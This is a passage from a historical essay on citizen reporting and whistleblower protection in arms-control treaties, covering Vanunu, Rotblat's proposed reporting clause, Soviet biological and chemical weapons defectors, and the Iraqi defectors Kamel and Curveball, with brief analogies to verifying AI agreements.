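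The first step differs from the European procedure because Portnoy gave the initial decision to the accused country's main enemy rather than to an international body like the Commission. He recognised that this could expose legitimate military secrets, and that the enemy might insist on an inspection which the accused country regarded as a pretext for spying. He answered that both countries had joined the agreement freely and would want to preserve it, but admitted that international politics often doesn't work so logically. He therefore wanted reporting to begin as an auxiliary method.

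Portnoy said less about how the arrangement would affect the person reporting. A Soviet technician might think she was writing to an international organisation, but American intelligence officers would read her letter. Her government could then call her a spy with some justification. The German supreme court had insisted in the 1920s that a loyal citizen never takes such matters to a foreign power, and Portnoy's procedure would have passed her report to one.

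The filter is also weakest for the violations that make reporting attractive, which are those that satellites can't detect, such as work inside a laboratory. The adversary would often have nothing to compare a technician's letter with, and would have to either dismiss a report that might be true or demand an inspection based on a stranger's claim.

### A trial run on multiple warheads

Portnoy proposed trying the system on multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. MIRVs could multiply a country's striking power without adding launchers, which made a surprise attack on the other side's missiles look more feasible. At the time, the United States had begun to deploy them on land, and the Soviet Union was testing its own.

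Satellite images can show the number of missiles but not how many warheads each one carries. To count the warheads, an inspector would have to stand within a few feet of the missile, and the host country could change them before he arrived. Surprise visits might have solved this, but Portnoy thought it very unlikely that either side would let foreign inspectors move freely enough to make them.

He therefore combined several methods. The two countries would ban both testing and deployment. Each would use its own instruments to check for tests. Without further tests, the Soviet Union could not trust its MIRVs enough to deploy them in a destabilising way. American deployment would show up in congressional debates, budgets, procurement contracts and the press. Citizens' reports would add some assurance about what the missiles actually carried.

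The system would have run inside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both countries would periodically publish the agreement in their newspapers, and each would mail test letters from inside the other. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and classify the mail. Each government would then check reports about the other against its own intelligence and raise anything serious at a session of the talks.

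This was a sensible choice of problem because it relied on a fact that people could know and satellites could not detect. But it suited the argument from numbers less well, because many of the people who handle missile warheads are soldiers. Melman had warned in a footnote that armed forces contain a large share of a country's technical skills, and that military discipline could serve a secret programme. A crew might know exactly how many warheads it had installed but have very little opportunity to report the number by letter.

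The agreements the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 did not limit missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Both countries deployed them in large numbers, and neither gave its citizens an address where they could send reports.

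## Mordechai Vanunu and the treaty right to report

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, had no international authority to write to, so in 1986 he took what he knew to a newspaper. Israel abducted him and imprisoned him for 18 years. Several proposed treaty clauses would protect people in roughly his position, but it is less clear that they would have protected him.

### What he knew

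Vanunu began work in 1976 at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near the town of Dimona. Hall (2026), in *40 years later*, an article for an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, describes how Vanunu turned against government policy in the early 1980s. He opposed the 1982 Lebanon war and campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens of Israel. The plant's security office questioned him three times in 1984. The plant laid him off early the next year, but his trade union got him his job back. He then secretly photographed the site before resigning in October 1985. *Revealed*, the resulting Sunday Times story, reported that he took more than 60 photographs.

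Vanunu helped produce nuclear materials but had not assembled bombs. He could describe how the plant separated plutonium and made the ingredients for tritium, a gas that increases the power of a fission bomb. Bianet's Turkish column *Vanunu’yu hatırlama zamanı…* notes that he offered no concrete evidence that Israel was making two-stage thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful.

Vanunu said that the plant produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon used about 4 kilograms. From these figures, experts estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 weapons. That many weapons would need 600 kilograms, or 20 years of output at the rate he gave. He had worked at the plant for only nine years, so at best he could vouch for about 270 kilograms, enough for 67 weapons. The rest of the estimate depended on what the experts assumed about earlier years. According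 to an article reposted as *October 5, 1986* (2018), the newspaper's own scientists calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, around ten times the previous estimate.

### How the Sunday Times checked his story

The Sunday Times was nervous about hoaxes because three years earlier it had fallen for forged diaries attributed to Hitler. One of the journalists involved later recalled in The Independent that the staff wondered whether Vanunu was an Israeli spy, an Arab plant or a con man. The reporter Peter Hounam questioned him in Sydney for nearly two weeks and then brought him to London, where a team of about 12 people kept checking his story.

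The nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby found that Vanunu's flow rates for the plant were consistent with the amount of plutonium he said it made, and concluded that his testimony was "totally convincing". In the United States, the former bomb designer Theodore Taylor studied the photographs and a transcript.

Vanunu's evidence came close to meeting Portnoy's fourth condition, that someone can determine whether a report is true. A fraud would have struggled to invent so many technical details that fitted together. But nobody could visit Dimona, so the experts could judge only whether his account was consistent and plausible, and whether he had worked on the processes he described.

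The checking also took weeks. According to Hounam's account in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Vanunu became irritated with the journalists looking after him and upset that the paper had delayed the story. He started going for walks alone. In Leicester Square he met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Agents drugged and seized him there on 30 September 1986. The Sunday Times published his information five days later, while he was on a ship to Israel.

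An international authority would have faced much the same problem, because a serious accusation takes time to check and the person who made it may be in the most danger during that time. The authority would therefore have to protect people as soon as they make a report, before anyone knows whether it is true. It would end up protecting some people who were mistaken or lying, but that is probably worth accepting.

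### Prison, and the restrictions afterwards

Israel at first denied to the British authorities that it was holding Vanunu. He told reporters about his abduction by writing the date, place and flight number on his hand and holding it against the window of the van taking him to court.

A court tried Vanunu in secret and sentenced him in March 1988 to 18 years in prison. The Jewish Press (2019) lists the offences as treason, aggravated espionage, and collecting secret information with intent to impair state security. *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) summarises his defence as being that he wanted to force Israel to acknowledge its weapons and open the programme to inspection so that it could disarm. He spent the first eleven and a half years of his sentence in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International.

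Israel released Vanunu from prison in April 2004 but did not let him leave the country. Amnesty International (2010) reports that officials considered administrative detention, or holding him without trial, until the attorney general rejected it as illegal. They instead issued a renewable order that forbids him to travel abroad, enter foreign embassies or talk to foreigners without permission. In 2010 he served three more months in prison for breaking the order.

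Israeli courts have repeatedly upheld the restrictions. In one ruling, reported in The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, the judges said that he still had unrevealed secrets that would endanger the state if he disclosed them. This claim is hard to assess because the judges relied on material that the public cannot see. But when the Supreme Court turned him down again in December 2019, he had been away from Dimona for 34 years. In July 2024 Vanunu wrote that the authorities had renewed the restrictions for another year, and Hall, writing in September 2026, says he has still not been allowed to leave.

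Vanunu's disclosure did not lead to an inspection, and no agency had the authority to follow up. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons accept international inspectors, and it still neither confirms nor denies that it has such weapons. Hall adds that informed people in Britain and the United States already knew much of what Vanunu revealed. He mainly informed the public, and he suffered greatly for it.

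### Rotblat's right and duty to report

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who revived the idea of citizen reporting in 1992, was one of Vanunu's defenders. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and then helped found Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons require every member to make reporting violations a right and a civic duty under its national law.

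He began with how much error a treaty can tolerate. For other weapons, he wrote, verification that is 90–95% effective is generally acceptable. He thought existing methods could verify cuts down to a few per cent of the nuclear arsenals of the time. But like Portnoy, he saw that a few hidden weapons would matter far more once everyone else had given theirs up. Verification would then have to be almost perfect, and he doubted that technology alone could achieve that.

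Like Melman, he expected citizens to close the gap because a secret programme would involve many people. His argument, like Melman's, is weaker for finished weapons that are already hidden than for new ones.

The legal part of his proposal is its main strength. It would reverse the Reichsgericht's rule by legally requiring people to send evidence of a violation to the international authority. He recognised that governments might object to a treaty dictating their domestic law, and replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty. Britain, for example, had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own.

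The duty to report is harder to defend than the right, because someone who stayed silent, perhaps because her children could suffer, would be breaking the law. Rotblat also wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of experts and watch for changes of job, unusual recruitment, or a researcher who stopped publishing. He thought they could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, but tracking scientists in this way is still surveillance, even if other scientists do it.

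Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, investigated whether anyone who made a report was acting in good faith, and perhaps penalised deliberate falsehoods. These rules would reduce hoaxes. They would also require a frightened technician to give her name to an office that might leak it, and to trust that nobody would mistake an honest error for a lie.

### His answer to the charge of disloyalty

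Rotblat accepted that reporting carries a stigma and thought its origin was understandable. Groups need loyalty to survive, so they develop codes against telling tales, which stronger members then exploit to keep their victims quiet. People also belong to several groups at once, including a family, a profession and a nation. Rotblat held that loyalty to the larger group comes first because it can give its members more security. He argued that because nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, people should now extend their loyalty to mankind while remaining loyal to their country.

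This argument depends on people agreeing about what makes them safer. Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*, a Reuters report from 2004, says most Israelis despised Vanunu as a traitor and saw the country's presumed nuclear weapons as insurance against larger enemies and another Holocaust. Vanunu said he had acted to save Israel from a "new holocaust". Both sides appealed to survival, and an appeal to mankind doesn't settle which was right.

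Among people punished for putting humanity above national law, Rotblat listed the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, Vanunu, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed after convicting them of conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union. Including the Rosenbergs raises another difficulty, because a government could fairly ask why helping a rival power should count as loyalty to mankind.

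His legal proposal answers that question better than his moral one because it specifies who may receive the information and covers only violations of an agreement the government has signed. Citizens could also rely on it without feeling loyalty to mankind.

### What the clauses promise

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had written a model for such a clause by 1960, as part of a plan to revise the United Nations Charter. Under their clause, which Rotblat quotes, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report all such information" to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for "the provision of asylum to them and their families". No nation could penalise "directly, or indirectly" any person or organisation that supplied information.

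The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that lawyers, scientists and campaigners first published in 1997, follows the same approach. Avery (2013), in *Protecting Whistleblowers*, describes a system that combines citizen reporting with routine inspections, challenge inspections, satellite photography and sensors. People who report suspected violations would receive protection "through the Convention including the right of asylum". The value of this broad promise would depend on which country had to provide asylum and how soon.

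While governments were negotiating the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Mian and colleagues urged them to include a "Rotblat clause", which would oblige citizens to report forbidden activities and protect those who did. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records that the negotiators did not agree to it.

The finished treaty has no comparable provision. Its Article 4 covers countries that give up nuclear weapons. Philippe and Mian explain in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* that a nuclear-armed state that joins before disarming must submit a legally binding plan, with deadlines, to an authority that the members choose. Article 5 requires members to act against forbidden activities by people under their jurisdiction, including with criminal penalties. But the treaty does not stop members from punishing an engineer who reports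 a colleague for building a bomb.

### Why a refugee claim might fail

Without a special clause, a whistleblower who flees must rely on ordinary refugee law. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion.

The Convention does not define persecution. The UN refugee agency's handbook treats a threat to life or freedom on one of those five grounds as persecution, and says that other serious human rights violations on the same grounds would also qualify. It distinguishes persecution from punishment for an ordinary crime, and punishment for political opinions from punishment for a politically motivated act.

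That second distinction is a problem for anyone who reveals state secrets, because a government can say that its secrecy law applies to everybody and that it would also have prosecuted a technician who sold the same photographs for money. The whistleblower has a stronger claim if the likely punishment is excessive or arbitrary, or if the government is really punishing her for her views.

Vanunu's years in solitary confinement would support such a claim, but if he had applied in London in September 1986, an official would have had to predict that confinement.

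When Vanunu did apply for asylum, he was in Israel, and Norway rejected his application on that ground, according to Ynetnews' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request*. The minister responsible also cited foreign policy. Space War's *Israeli nuclear whistleblower still wants asylum in Norway* later relayed press reports that he had met all the conditions for asylum and that the Norwegian government had asked for the refusal. Sweden and Ireland also turned him down because he was applying from abroad. Szilard's asylum offices would have avoided this problem by letting people apply without first leaving their country.

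### Would the clauses have helped Vanunu?

If the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention had been in force in 1986 but Israel had not joined, Israel would have had no obligations under it, and Vanunu could not have used it as a defence in an Israeli court. The convention's promise of protection abroad might not have covered him either, because it applies to people who report violations, and a country that never joined cannot violate the convention.

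Rotblat proposed putting pressure on countries that refused to join. Other states would treat a refusal as a declaration that the country wanted nuclear weapons, and would respond with economic sanctions and strict import controls. He used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his example. Israel has stayed outside the NPT for decades without facing such measures, so governments probably would not apply his rule to their allies.

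A better clause would oblige every member to protect anyone who reports a forbidden weapons programme, wherever the programme is. Vanunu spent his last weeks of freedom in London hotels, with a newspaper as his only protection. Under such a clause, the British government could have given him guarded housing and legal status, and perhaps talked him out of flying to Rome.

A formal right to asylum would not have stopped Vanunu's abduction, since kidnapping was already a crime in Italy. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Italian government tried to find out whether Israel had violated Italian sovereignty, and that Israel promised "clarifications". A treaty could make seizing a reporter a violation in itself and require members to demand the person's return, but a non-member would still face only the pressure that other governments chose to apply.

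Such pressure can have some effect. Hounam says the Mossad team had orders to do nothing in London that might damage relations between the British and Israeli prime ministers, Margaret Thatcher and Shimon Peres. If he is right, the risk of offending Britain protected Vanunu there, but Mossad got around it by moving him to another country.

Vanunu would have been in a stronger position if Israel had joined the treaty, but his protection would still have depended on its wording. Rotblat's clause covers reports to an international authority, and Vanunu went to the press. The court also convicted him of collecting secret information, so a rule that protected only supplying it might have left him open to prosecution for taking the photographs. Anyone drafting asylum rules for AI whistleblowers would have to deal with the same gaps.

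Vanunu would also have needed a right to leave Israel. He married a Norwegian professor in 2015, and Norway later invited him to live there with her, as Jewish News reported in *Nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu invited to immigrate to Norway*, but Israel still did not let him leave.

The clause would also share the weakness of Bohn's reporting law, since the government enforcing it might be the one breaking the treaty. Such a government could try the defendant in a closed court and call them an ordinary spy. The clause would probably help most where judges were independent and part of the government did not know about the programme.

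### Phones and open data

Around 2012, some arms control specialists hoped that ordinary people could gather evidence without the access Vanunu had. Bansak imagined whole populations monitoring a ban on nuclear tests by installing an app that would turn their phones into earthquake detectors. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate, *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification* (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim) considered how such monitoring might work in developing countries. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim, from Egypt, was fairly hopeful. He pointed out that people in Japan had mapped radiation after the Fukushima accident by pooling their own readings, and that a phone with a small attachment could measure radiation.

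Rajagopalan (2013), writing from India, replied that participants might face considerable personal risk even if they broke no law. Indian officials had objected to Google Maps because it showed sensitive sites, so they were unlikely to welcome citizens who collected data for a foreign agency. She also doubted that many people would volunteer, since much of the public in developing countries saw arms control as a tool of Western domination. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim (2013), from Malaysia, thought laws like Rotblat's would not overcome this cynicism on their own. He looked to engineers and exporters who had their own reasons to keep dangerous parts out of the wrong hands. Rajagopalan answered that many small Indian firms did not even follow existing rules.

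Analysis of open data has its own bias. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* observes that analysts and resources are concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. These analysts tend to study countries their own governments already distrust, so a violation by an ally may get much less attention.

Phones and satellites also mostly pick up physical effects outside a facility, such as tremors, radiation and new buildings. They could not have supplied the flow rates inside Dimona. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim noted that an Iranian opposition group had revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in 2002. He wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to give professionals and citizens a safe, anonymous way to send it information. Rotblat would have thrown such messages away. That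 seems too strict, because inspectors could check technical details as specific as Vanunu's without knowing who sent them.

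## Soviet weapons scientists who spoke, and the many who did not

The Soviet Union ran a much larger secret programme than Israel's. It had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but tens of thousands of people went on working on such weapons for the Soviet state in breach of the treaty. None of them spoke out publicly early on, but two defectors were enough to change what Western governments believed.

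### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, in 1973 and 1974, soon after signing the convention. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. He estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that older Ministry of Defence laboratories probably employed another 15,000. Other estimates for Biopreparat range from 30,000 to 40,000. Its main agents included plague, anthrax and smallpox, and Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available for launch before 1985.

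The cover was plausible because civilian and military biology use much of the same equipment. Staff also prepared false explanations for visitors. At one institute in Leningrad, they said that milling machines were for grinding salt and that chambers for testing explosive aerosols were part of an agricultural project.

Biopreparat divided its work among 52 sites. Some institutes did advanced research and handed the results to others for development, while some sites were only workshops or garages, where a mechanic may have had no idea what he was supporting. But many of the scientists and technicians held a special security clearance that identified them as part of a biological weapons programme, so they knew what kind of work it was, even if few of them could see all of it.

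Hoffman (2010) concludes in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. The paper published internal documents from the last years of the Soviet Union. In May 1990, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective history of the programme.

### What Western governments suspected

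In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak was a rare piece of physical evidence. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (Harvard Sussex Program, 2002) notes that it was the only unnatural outbreak detected during all the Soviet and Western offensive programmes.

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of intelligence suggesting a violation. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, later took part in all the site visits. He wrote in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group on verification, that it took a defector to make the intelligence credible enough for senior policymakers to act.

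Davis criticizes the delay more harshly, saying that Western governments closed intelligence desks after 1972 and came to think that only nuclear weapons mattered. In 1979, despite Sverdlovsk, a senior British official described the biological threat as "nebulous".

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed the Leningrad institute with the supposed salt grinders, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to his obituary in The Irish Times, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, he described a network of secret laboratories working on anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and other diseases. He could also explain what the equipment was for, which an outside observer could only guess.

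The public heard none of this at first. The Spectator (1993) claimed that the British press had never printed the defector's name before that January. President George Bush met Gorbachev at Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not mention the programme. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a private joint protest. That August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had a reply ready for his American counterpart: "We have no biological weapons."

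Under continued pressure, Gorbachev invited the two governments to send a team. In January 1991 it visited four institutes, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were doing research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. This single incident gives some support to the old proposal that inspectors should routinely interview scientists, because the technicians had not contacted anyone abroad but told the truth to foreign visitors in person.

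Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was a colonel and a deputy director of Biopreparat. He left for the United States in 1992 after 17 years in the organisation. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat's work. Kelly agrees that Alibek had a better overview than Pasechnik. Alibek had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

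### Where the visits stalled

In August 1992 Britain and the United States protested again, after receiving new information from a defector whom Kelly does not name. The following month they and Russia issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. It recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, and Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

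Visitors went to four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including a return to Obolensk. At the other three they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production halls in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But the two sides had agreed on only four visits in that round, and Russia used legal boundaries to decide what counted as one site. If the visitors wanted to see a suspicious building next door, they had to give up a visit elsewhere.

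The larger problem was that the visits covered only "non-military" sites. Kelly describes the Ministry of Defence laboratories as the centre of the programme and Biopreparat as its edge, and Russia never let the visitors into the ministry's laboratories. Russia also demanded visits in return. Its inspectors went to two Pfizer sites, and the drug company objected so strongly that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a verification protocol for the whole convention in 2001.

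The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the US secretary of state never answered. By then the visits had confirmed what Pasechnik said about the sites they covered, though the inspectors had found no single conclusive proof. He and Alibek had told the inspectors where to look and which explanations to doubt. But only Russia could open the military laboratories, and Western leaders thought they had a better chance of settling other issues with Russia.

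### Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov stayed in Russia and went to the press. He was a chemist at a secret Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, and he ran the department that protected it from foreign technical intelligence. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the weekly Moscow News that Russia was hiding work on new chemical weapons. The best known of these weapons are the Novichok nerve agents. In *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, Moynihan (1994) placed in the US Senate record an interview in which Mirzayanov explained that "it occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise".

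Security police arrested him on 22 October 1992 and held him for 12 days. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the police let neither his wife nor a lawyer see him. He was released after reform-minded legislators intervened, according to Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (2016). He lost his job, and his family lived on small grants from human rights groups.

Mirzayanov was charged with disclosing state secrets, but chemical weapons were not on Russia's list of secrets when the police arrested him. The prime minister added them retroactively the following March. When a closed trial opened in January 1994, Mirzayanov refused to attend because the constitution forbade prosecutions under secret laws, and he spent about another month in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 March.

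Foreign pressure seems to have been a major reason Mirzayanov was cleared. The US ambassador had publicly criticised the prosecution, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) reported that Yeltsin was eager to be rid of the case. Ossietzky and Vanunu were also tried in closed courts, but neither had a foreign government with that much influence pressing for his release. Mirzayanov then sued and won damages, but The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reported that a higher court overturned the award. A human rights activist suggested that the judges feared many other people might make similar claims.

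Rotblat's clause protects people who report violations of a treaty, so it might not have covered Mirzayanov. He spoke out before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, as a Russian foreign ministry official pointed out while he was in prison. The Independent likewise wrote that the research contradicted Russian leaders' pledges but broke no international agreement. Anyone drafting protection for AI whistleblowers would have to decide whether it covers people who expose preparations to get around a treaty still under negotiation.

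### Twenty-eight years to list the agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so it covered Novichok agents as soon as it took effect in 1997. But its strictest declaration and inspection rules apply to chemicals on a list called Schedule 1, which did not include the Novichok agents.

Mirzayanov's claims were also hard to prove because his article did not give the chemical structures. He published them in a memoir about 16 years later, but other publications gave conflicting structures. The treaty organisation's scientific advisers investigated in 2011 and could not confirm any of the claims, according to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*.

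Western governments could have helped, because they knew about the agents by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) say in *Updating the CWC* that these governments kept quiet during the negotiations because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that publicity would help others make the agents. The second reason is serious and would apply at least as strongly to AI. A researcher who exposed a forbidden training method might have to reveal the method to prove the violation, and anyone who read the proof could use the method.

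Treaty members added Novichok agents to the list only after someone used one. In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that summer after spraying her wrists with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 treaty members agreed by consensus to list two families of Novichok agents and one additional compound. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 28 years after the Moscow News article. Costanzi and Koblentz note that the list still omitted another family in Mirzayanov's memoir.

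### Why so few people spoke

In a programme this large, a report would have been almost certain if each person had even a one in a hundred chance of making one, independently of the others. The real chance must have been much lower, or people's decisions were far from independent. Probably both were true, since the same police and the same closed border affected everyone.

If a government had concluded in 1988 that no such programme existed because one so large would have leaked, it would have been badly wrong. This counts heavily against treating an absence of reports as proof of compliance, but much less against using reports to supplement other evidence. The available cases are also biased, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody eventually exposed. Insiders may also have told a government without the public finding out. Pasechnik's own disclosure stayed out of the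 newspapers for years, and Western intelligence may have had other informants whose names are still secret.

Ignorance explains the silence of people in the garages better than that of the laboratory scientists, many of whom had clearance for weapons work. Fear is a more plausible explanation for the scientists, though it is hard to measure. Russia jailed Mirzayanov under an elected president, while journalists and foreign embassies watched, so a Soviet scientist in 1980 had good reason to expect worse.

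The Biological Weapons Convention also gave scientists nobody to report to. It had no inspectorate, and only governments could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In practice a scientist had to reach a foreign government, which usually meant getting out of the country. A biographical entry, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, says that Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988 but that the authorities first let him travel abroad the following year.

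Fear and the lack of a channel fit the timing of the disclosures well, since they came as the Soviet system loosened and then collapsed. They don't fully explain why so few people spoke afterwards. In 1999, more than seven years after the Soviet Union ended, Davis still described the capability of the military laboratories as largely unknown.

Many who stayed silent may have liked the work and believed in it. Lowry (2018) reproduces a 1992 Baltimore Sun report about Eduard Sarkisian, a toxicologist who had joined a secret chemical weapons laboratory 13 years earlier. He remembered good pay, extra privileges and the sense of serving a good cause.

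That sense would have been easier to keep for anyone who believed the enemy was doing the same thing. Davis says the Soviet Union never believed that the United States would be so foolish as to give up its biological weapons, as it had announced in 1969. It is unclear how many ordinary staff shared this view, but to those who did, reporting would have looked like disarming their own side. Alibek was one of the few who could check. He toured old American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and saw derelict filling lines and decaying bunkers. The delegation claimed that the Americans had merely mothballed their programme, but the tour may have helped to change Alibek's mind, and he defected the next year.

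## Iraqi defectors, true and false

Visits to Soviet laboratories confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British. Iraq was harder for Western governments to assess, because two defectors contradicted each other about its weapons. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, said in 1995 that the country had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. From 2000, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball said that it was producing biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Kamel was right, and Curveball had invented his story. Yet in early 2003 the US secretary of state presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations, and the British prime minister quoted only the part of Kamel's account that supported a war.

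### A defection that shook documents loose

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under the supervision of a UN inspection team called UNSCOM. Iraq instead destroyed many of the weapons in secret and claimed to have no full record of the destruction. By July 1995 it had admitted making biological agents but still denied loading them into weapons. It was also threatening to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

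Kamel, who was also Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq dropped its deadline within a week and accused Kamel of hiding information from the inspectors without the leadership's knowledge. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM, recalled in the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the Iraqis pleaded almost hysterically for him to come to Baghdad before seeing Kamel in Amman.

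Ekeus went to Baghdad first. On 17 August Iraqi officials admitted that they had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, as he was on his way to the airport, they diverted him to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel. An IAEA report says the inspectors saw more than 100 metal trunks and boxes of documents and other material there. The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for a chicken farm. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, notes that Iraq later admitted it had burned the rest of the papers at another farm a few days before the visit.

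Iraq made some of its most important admissions before Ekeus first interviewed Kamel on 22 August. The government probably assumed that Kamel would reveal everything and tried to make its own disclosures first. A second *Note by the Secretary-General*, from December 1995, says the disclosures confirmed what the inspectors had long believed and saved them a great deal of time. An insider can evidently be useful just by escaping his government's reach, because the government then has to guess what he will say.

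### What Kamel said about destruction

The interview lasted about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that Kamel named sites, engineers and production methods. He said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But he also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints, computer disks about the nuclear programme and two hidden missile launchers, and that staff had taken documents home. By his account, the government wanted to be able to make the weapons again.

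The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reached much the same conclusion about the weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, part of a US presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, summarises the group's findings. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and probably destroyed its last bulk biological agent by 1992. Inspections were more intrusive than Saddam had expected, so he ordered Kamel to get rid of the biological stocks.

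In 1995 this was hard to believe. Ekeus told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel, and pointed out that Iraq never proved it had destroyed many of its biological weapons. Iraq said it had given the destruction orders orally, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says*. Iraq had also made false claims about destroying weapons before. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to hide that it had been making its own missile engines.

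Kamel was also vague about details. He told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then said moments later that it had done so before they arrived. A British intelligence official told the Iraq Inquiry that there was some doubt whether Kamel was as well placed to know about the chemical weapons as about the biological ones.

Verifying that a weapon exists is generally easier than verifying that it no longer does. Pasechnik could direct inspectors to a laboratory, and Kamel could direct them to a burial site, but the fragments there would not show that nothing remained elsewhere. An engineer who reported that her company had deleted a forbidden AI model would face the same difficulty as Kamel, because a copy might survive without her knowledge.

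### How Curveball's story reached the United Nations

Curveball was a chemical engineer named Alwan. German intelligence questioned him in Germany and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The reports described several mobile production units, one of which had supposedly been making biological agents since 1997. He also claimed to have been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998.

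Americans may have been responsible for some of the exaggeration. Five senior German intelligence officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. Their account is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident, and they had an obvious interest in shifting the blame.

Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to check him. It thought a source was validated if analysts found his information credible. CIA analysts found his story detailed and technically plausible, but they could not tell from his reports whether he had worked where he said he had.

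Several people had doubts about Curveball. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to check for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. Curveball was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said that the Americans could not meet him partly because he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

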